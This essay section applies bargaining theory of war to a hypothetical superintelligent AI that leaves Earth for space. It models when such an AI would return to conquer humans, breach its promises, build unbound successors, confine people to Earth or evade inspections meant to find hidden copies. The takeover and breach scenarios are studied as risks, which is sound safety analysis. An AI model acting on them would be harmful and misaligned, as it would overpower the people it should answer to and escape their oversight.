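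### Why a growing party's promise is weak

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) points out that war destroys things both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why sensible governments might fight anyway. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff about them. The second is that even when both sides can see a good bargain, they may be unable to trust each other to keep it, because no higher authority would enforce it.

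Let p be an AI's chance of winning a war against humans, and d the fraction of the disputed resources that the war would destroy. If the winner takes the rest, the AI can expect p(1 − d) of the resources from fighting and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With the invented values p = 0.4 and d = 0.2, that is 32% for the AI and 48% for humans, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives the AI between 32% and 52%.

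If the AI then grows until p = 0.95, it can expect 76% from a war, and humans can expect 4%. If it had agreed to take half, it would now do better by fighting, or by threatening to fight unless humans gave up more. Humans can foresee this when they make the original bargain.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this prospect makes the declining side attack. Let Δ be the rise in p between one round of bargaining and the next. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side does better by fighting at once when

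Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what it gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys. In the example Δ is 0.55, so the left side is 0.44, the right side is 0.2, and humans would attack before the AI could get away. If a war would destroy half of everything, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile, since Δ cannot exceed 1.

Fearon stresses that the declining side in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects the other side to attack. People might therefore have a reason to stop an AI from leaving even if they were certain it would never start a war. After leaving, it could demand the orbits around the Earth, then a say in what humans build, and people would have to agree each time.

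The bargain can also cause the shift in power. Governments find it hard to divide territory that makes its owner stronger, and Powell gives the Golan Heights in 1967 as an example. Space would be a far larger example, because it contains nearly all the energy and material within reach. In a model of Fearon's that Powell describes, the two sides fight only if a single concession shifts power by a large amount. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the rising side keeps making demands small enough that the other side would rather give way than fight. If an AI expanded gradually, it might therefore never make sense for humans to resist.

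### When coming back starts to pay

Whether the AI will later return by force depends on what it would gain and lose. Let G be the value of the Earth to it and C what it would lose in overcoming human resistance. The AI gains by returning once G is greater than C.

A formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives a rough idea of how C changes. It describes two forces of equal quality that shoot at each other until one has nothing left. If the stronger side starts with strength A and the weaker with H, the stronger side loses

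C = A − √(A² − H²).

Set human strength at 1, and suppose that the AI starts level with humans and doubles every five years while they stay the same.

| Years after leaving | Strength of the AI | What it would lose by conquering humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 17 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 28 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

If taking the Earth is worth 0.01 to the AI, returning becomes worthwhile after about 28 years. If it is worth a tenth of that, returning becomes worthwhile after about 45 years, only 17 years later. The Earth's value to the AI could also grow, as the value of the Black Hills did.

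If the AI kept outgrowing humans, its losses from conquering them would fall towards zero, even though humans would probably grow too and no war with a superintelligence would follow Lanchester's formula. The gain, G, would not necessarily fall. The AI therefore has a lasting reason to stay away only if returning would also make it lose something that does not shrink as it grows. For example, it might want humans to be left alone, or expect another powerful party to punish it. If R is the value of such reasons, the AI stays away in the long run only if R is at least G.

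### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans and whose goals conflict with ours. He thinks war between these systems and humans would be more likely than war between states, for three reasons.

Humans and AI systems would probably disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert test scores into a chance of victory, and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and Goldstein expects many people to assume humans could not lose. Optimism alone can rule out every bargain that both sides would accept. Suppose humans give themselves a 70% chance of winning, the AI gives itself 60%, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Humans would then want at least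 56% of the total and the AI at least 48%. These shares add up to 104%, so no division would satisfy both.

The second reason is the shift in power. Goldstein expects AI systems to improve steadily as developers use more data and computing, but also to gain some abilities suddenly and perhaps to improve themselves. In Fearon's and Powell's models, sudden gains are more dangerous than steady ones. An agreement on self-improvement would be especially hard to reach, because any compromise that allows a little self-improvement also allows a small shift in power.

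His third reason comes from Schelling, who observed that limits in war hold better when each side can retaliate in kind. States spare each other's cities partly because each has cities to lose. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres might be in human cities, where nobody could attack them without killing many people.

Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. He also suggests creating "a physical state for AI systems, such as Antarctica", so that any conflict could centre on its borders instead of becoming total. A domain in space would similarly give each side a place that the other must not enter. But his proposed cap on growth would be much harder to check in the asteroid belt than in Antarctica.

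His analysis also leaves out systems far stronger than humans. He writes that strategic models do not apply to them any more than they apply to people who step on ant-hills. Bargaining theory is therefore most useful for the period before an AI leaves, when it might still need human rockets or consent. Once it was far stronger than humans, its restraint would be closer to India's policy towards North Sentinel, which the islanders did not negotiate and could not enforce.

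### Is the Earth worth taking?

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares asking a superintelligence to spare that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would have no reason to pay if he had no wish to help you.

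Yudkowsky also does not think that humans could pay for their sunlight by trading. A country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything. In the MIRI essay's example, one country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the other needs 10 hours for each batch. If both want 30 of each, specializing and trading cuts the first country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the second's from 50 to 45. This shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the neighbour's land. Humans might also earn too little by trading, just as horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay.

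His argument depends on the AI not caring about humans at all. In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the same essay under another title, one reader quoted that conclusion and agreed with it. The serious disagreement is about how likely the AI is to care at least a little.

Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI alignment, argued in online discussions in 2023 that a superintelligence might well stay in its domain. He reasoned that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a very faint concern for them would be enough. AI systems might learn such concern from human writing, since many humans give some weight to the wishes of creatures much weaker than themselves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, has made a similar case. He adds that a superintelligence might spare humans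 as part of an indirect trade with distant civilizations that cared what happened to humans. Both men still think that an AI could kill a great many people while seizing power, when humans could still get in its way.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI is unlikely to have any particular concern. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune $77 at a time, he could pay for only 2.2 billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. This is a good answer to someone who expects an AI to care about humans by chance. It is weaker against Christiano, who thinks the way people build AI makes this concern more likely than most.

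Human behaviour gives some support to both sides. India pays for patrols around North Sentinel and gets almost nothing in return, but people have wiped out many species without deciding to. An AI that cared slightly about humans might still do much less for them than they would want. If it wanted our species to survive, it could be satisfied with a few thousand people in an enclosure. Keeping a promise to stay off the Earth would require much more of it.

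Yudkowsky also argues in his MIRI essay that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so without leaving them much of the solar system to live in. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### Rock, sunlight and distance

The figure for sunlight may also understate the Earth's value. The Earth contains about half the mass of the four inner planets, so a builder that needed rock and metal would give up far more by sparing it than by leaving a gap in its solar collectors. However, *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. The Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, but the heavier elements that make up about 1.3% of it have more than 4,000 times the mass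 of the Earth. An AI might therefore want the Earth very much if it could mine only solid bodies, but it would have little use for the Earth if it could mine the Sun.

A common objection is that the Earth's resources are the nearest. Mining companies dig in Australia instead of bringing ore from asteroids, although asteroids contain plenty of metal, and an AI that started on Earth would have the same reason to use nearby resources first. It might ruin the climate or the oceans long before it ran short of anything in space.

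That reason becomes much weaker once the AI has moved. Ignoring losses, lifting one kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules, compared with 2.8 million from the Moon and almost nothing from a small asteroid. For a factory in the asteroid belt, the Earth would be one of the most energy-intensive sources of material. Separation would therefore put distance between the two sides and also reduce what the AI would gain by taking the Earth. The most dangerous period would be before the AI had mines and factories elsewhere.

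### How long plenty would last

In a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2023, the programmer George Hotz argued that it would be harder for an AI to take resources from humans than to get them elsewhere in the solar system. He thought AI systems might take about 1,000 years to use up everything else and turn to the Earth. Yudkowsky answered that exponential growth exhausts any supply almost at once.

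The disagreement is mostly about how fast the AI would double its equipment. Everything that people have made and still use weighs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, the large moons of Jupiter and the asteroid belt together weigh about 1.44 × 10²⁴ kg. Growing from the first figure to the second takes

log₂(1.44 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.1 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 30 doublings.

If the AI doubled every 23 years, about as fast as the world economy does now, this would take some 700 years. If it doubled every five years, it would take about 150 years, and if it doubled every year, about 30. Hotz's 1,000 years would mean a doubling time of 33 years, slower than today's economy. That seems long for machines that can build copies of themselves and don't have to raise children.

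Adding Venus, which has over three times the mass of all those bodies together, would extend the 150 years of growth by only about a decade. Taking the Earth as well would roughly double the AI's supply and add about five more years.

The AI would consume most of the material near the end. If its consumption doubled every five years, it would have used only about a thousandth of the material fifty years before it ran out. By then it could have kept its promise for a century while giving up almost nothing, so people could learn very little from that record about what it would do once supplies became scarce.

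An AI need not grow until everything is gone. It might reach some goal and stop, or send its surplus machines to other stars. Its exponential growth would also have to end eventually, whether or not it took the Earth, since even a civilization spreading at the speed of light could not keep doubling every five years. Five extra years of growth is a small reward for destroying the only known living world. But Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because an AI that sees no value in that world would still gain something by destroying it.

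### Breaches from the human side

People could break the agreement as well. An AI in space would have most to fear from another superintelligence, and if humans had built one, they could presumably build a second. A new rival on Earth might be only a nuisance, because it would start with far fewer computers than an AI that already had much of the solar system at its disposal. But the AI in space could still decide that disarming humans once would be easier than worrying about them for thousands of years.

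A superintelligence could also put small machines on Earth to watch anyone who might build a rival. This would take a tiny share of its resources and might leave people free to live as they liked, but it would end the separation, because human inspectors would be searching for exactly such machines.

A shared system of inspection would be better for both sides. Inspectors who count AI chips to rule out a hidden copy of the AI would also find much of the equipment needed to train a rival. If they published their records, the AI could check on humans without sending anything to Earth. Inspectors would have as much trouble finding small sites used to train a rival as small sites hiding a copy.

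Human expansion into space could cause a second kind of dispute. An agreement would have to specify whether people could go ahead with their plans for a lunar reactor and data-centre satellites. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long institutions run by human-level AI could last, lists actions that a dominant institution might stop others from taking: building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving its domain by settling empty parts of space. An AI that had promised to leave people alone on Earth could therefore later confine them there.

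Nobody can sign for all humans either, or control what they all do. Britain could not keep its own settlers behind the line of 1763, and a single company could break an agreement that every government had accepted. An AI looking for an excuse to break the agreement would soon find a violation to cite. The agreement could require governments to stop and punish individual violators, much as the treaty with the Lakota did, but a body with members from both sides would have to judge the cases.

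Governments might also fight each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that one will attack before another succeeds. If the world had sent its superintelligence away, a government losing such a race might invite it back as an ally. The AI could then return with that government's permission, while all the others called its return a breach.

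### Factions and successors

So far we have assumed that the AI is a single party with fixed aims. It might not stay that way if it spread across the solar system, because signal delays would force distant parts to make many decisions by themselves.

Powell shows how a division inside one side can lead to war even when each side as a whole would be better off at peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whichever faction rules the AI's side keeps 80% of its resources and leaves 20% to the other faction. In peacetime, the ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power, so it can expect half of whatever its side owns. If it conquers the Earth, it has a 90% chance of staying in power and can expect 74%. If it has a 95% chance of winning and the war destroys a tenth of the resources, it can expect 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.74, or about 63% of the total, from fighting. Peace could give it at most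 half, even if humans handed over everything they had, so no human offer could satisfy it.

The AI might also build a successor that has made no promises. Some people hope for superintelligences that are content with a little energy. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last, because a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get what it wants is to build a more energetic one. Companies on Earth would also see an unambitious AI as a failure and try again.

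An agreement could explicitly bind the AI's successors, as treaties bind later governments. The AI would then be responsible for anything it built or copied. Such a clause would make a breach easier to identify, but the AI that built the successor might be the only party strong enough to enforce it.

### Leaving in stages

Powell's condition suggests that departing in stages could reduce the danger. In the first example, where war would destroy a fifth of the resources, humans attack if the AI's chance of winning rises by more than 0.25 between one agreement and the next. A single rise from 0.4 to 0.95 therefore leads to war, but the same increase split into three rises of about 0.18 need not, if the two sides make a new agreement after each one.

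Humans might let the AI leave in stages, starting with a station on the Moon and a limited number of launches. They could inspect the data centres it had left before allowing the next stage. They would keep some control until the AI could build everything it needed from local material and no longer depended on equipment from the Earth. Leaving in stages could keep the peace during the departure, but by the end humans would be just as weak as if the AI had left all at once.

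### Leaving something behind

The AI could leave valuable property where humans could destroy it, as a kind of bond. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a price list for acts of war. Applied to AI, each human city could be matched with a particular cluster of computers, so that both sides would know which cluster the AI would lose if it destroyed that city.

Property left as a bond would have to be worth more to the AI than the Earth, and it is hard to think of anything that would stay that valuable. Software and data would be poor bonds because the AI can copy them before it leaves. A factory or a cluster of computers is worth no more than the cost of replacing it, which would become trivial for an AI that kept growing. The AI might also recover its property in a surprise attack before humans could destroy it. Any computers left as a bond could run a copy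 of the AI, so inspectors would have to guard them.

A bond could still help for the first few decades, when it would be hard to replace and the AI would have the strongest reason to use nearby resources. A unique bond would remain useful for longer. For example, if the AI wanted to study life on Earth, conquest might destroy that life. But then the AI would stay away because of its own interests, and humans would not need to hold anything.

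### Several superintelligences

If several superintelligences of similar strength lived in space, each might stop the others from taking the Earth. The one that took it would get richer, and the rest would have reason to prevent that. Their strength would grow along with any violator's, so the threat they posed would not fade as human resistance would.

The arrangement could also fail if the parties meant to restrain each other agree to divide what they were protecting. Russia, Prussia and Austria each had reason to stop the others from taking Poland, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided it among themselves. Because each took a share, this preserved the balance between them just as well as leaving Poland alone would have.

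Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether superintelligences could make such a deal. Hotz thought they would have too much reason to lie to one another, and that showing each other their code would expose them to attack. In that case, they might keep fighting, with humans caught between them. Yudkowsky expected them to come to terms with each other and leave humans out. They could then agree to protect the Earth as easily as to divide it, and their choice would depend on whether any of them cared about humans. Several AI parties would therefore be safer than one mainly if at least one of them wanted humans to survive and was strong enough to punish the others for breaking the agreement.

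### An institution that does not forget

*AGI and Lock-in* describes the most ambitious support for such an agreement, an institution that would pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions change because their members die, get bored or want other things. AI systems could store the original goals digitally, with enough copies and error checking to prevent any loss. In a hard case, they could start a fresh copy of an early system, explain the situation and ask what it would decide. The institution's permanent rules could include a ban on entering the Earth.

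It could also put decisions to a vote among systems with different histories. If each of 11 systems had an independent 10% chance of having drifted from the original goals, a majority would have drifted only about three times in 10,000. The vote would not protect against a change that affected all of them in the same way, such as an argument that convinced them all.

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that such institutions are feasible, but it doesn't claim that anyone is likely to build one. It assumes that people could give AI systems the goals they intended, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. It also assumes that the institution would have enough military and economic power to defend itself, so humans would first have to create something that could dominate them for ever, and any mistake in its rules would remain in force as long as the rules did.

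If people could build such an institution, it would solve the commitment problem more directly than stages or bonds could, because the AI's growing strength would serve a goal that included leaving the Earth alone. They would have to build it before the AI left, while they could still examine the AI and refuse to let it go. If the AI designed its own institution in space, nobody on Earth could check whether that institution would hold it to the agreement.
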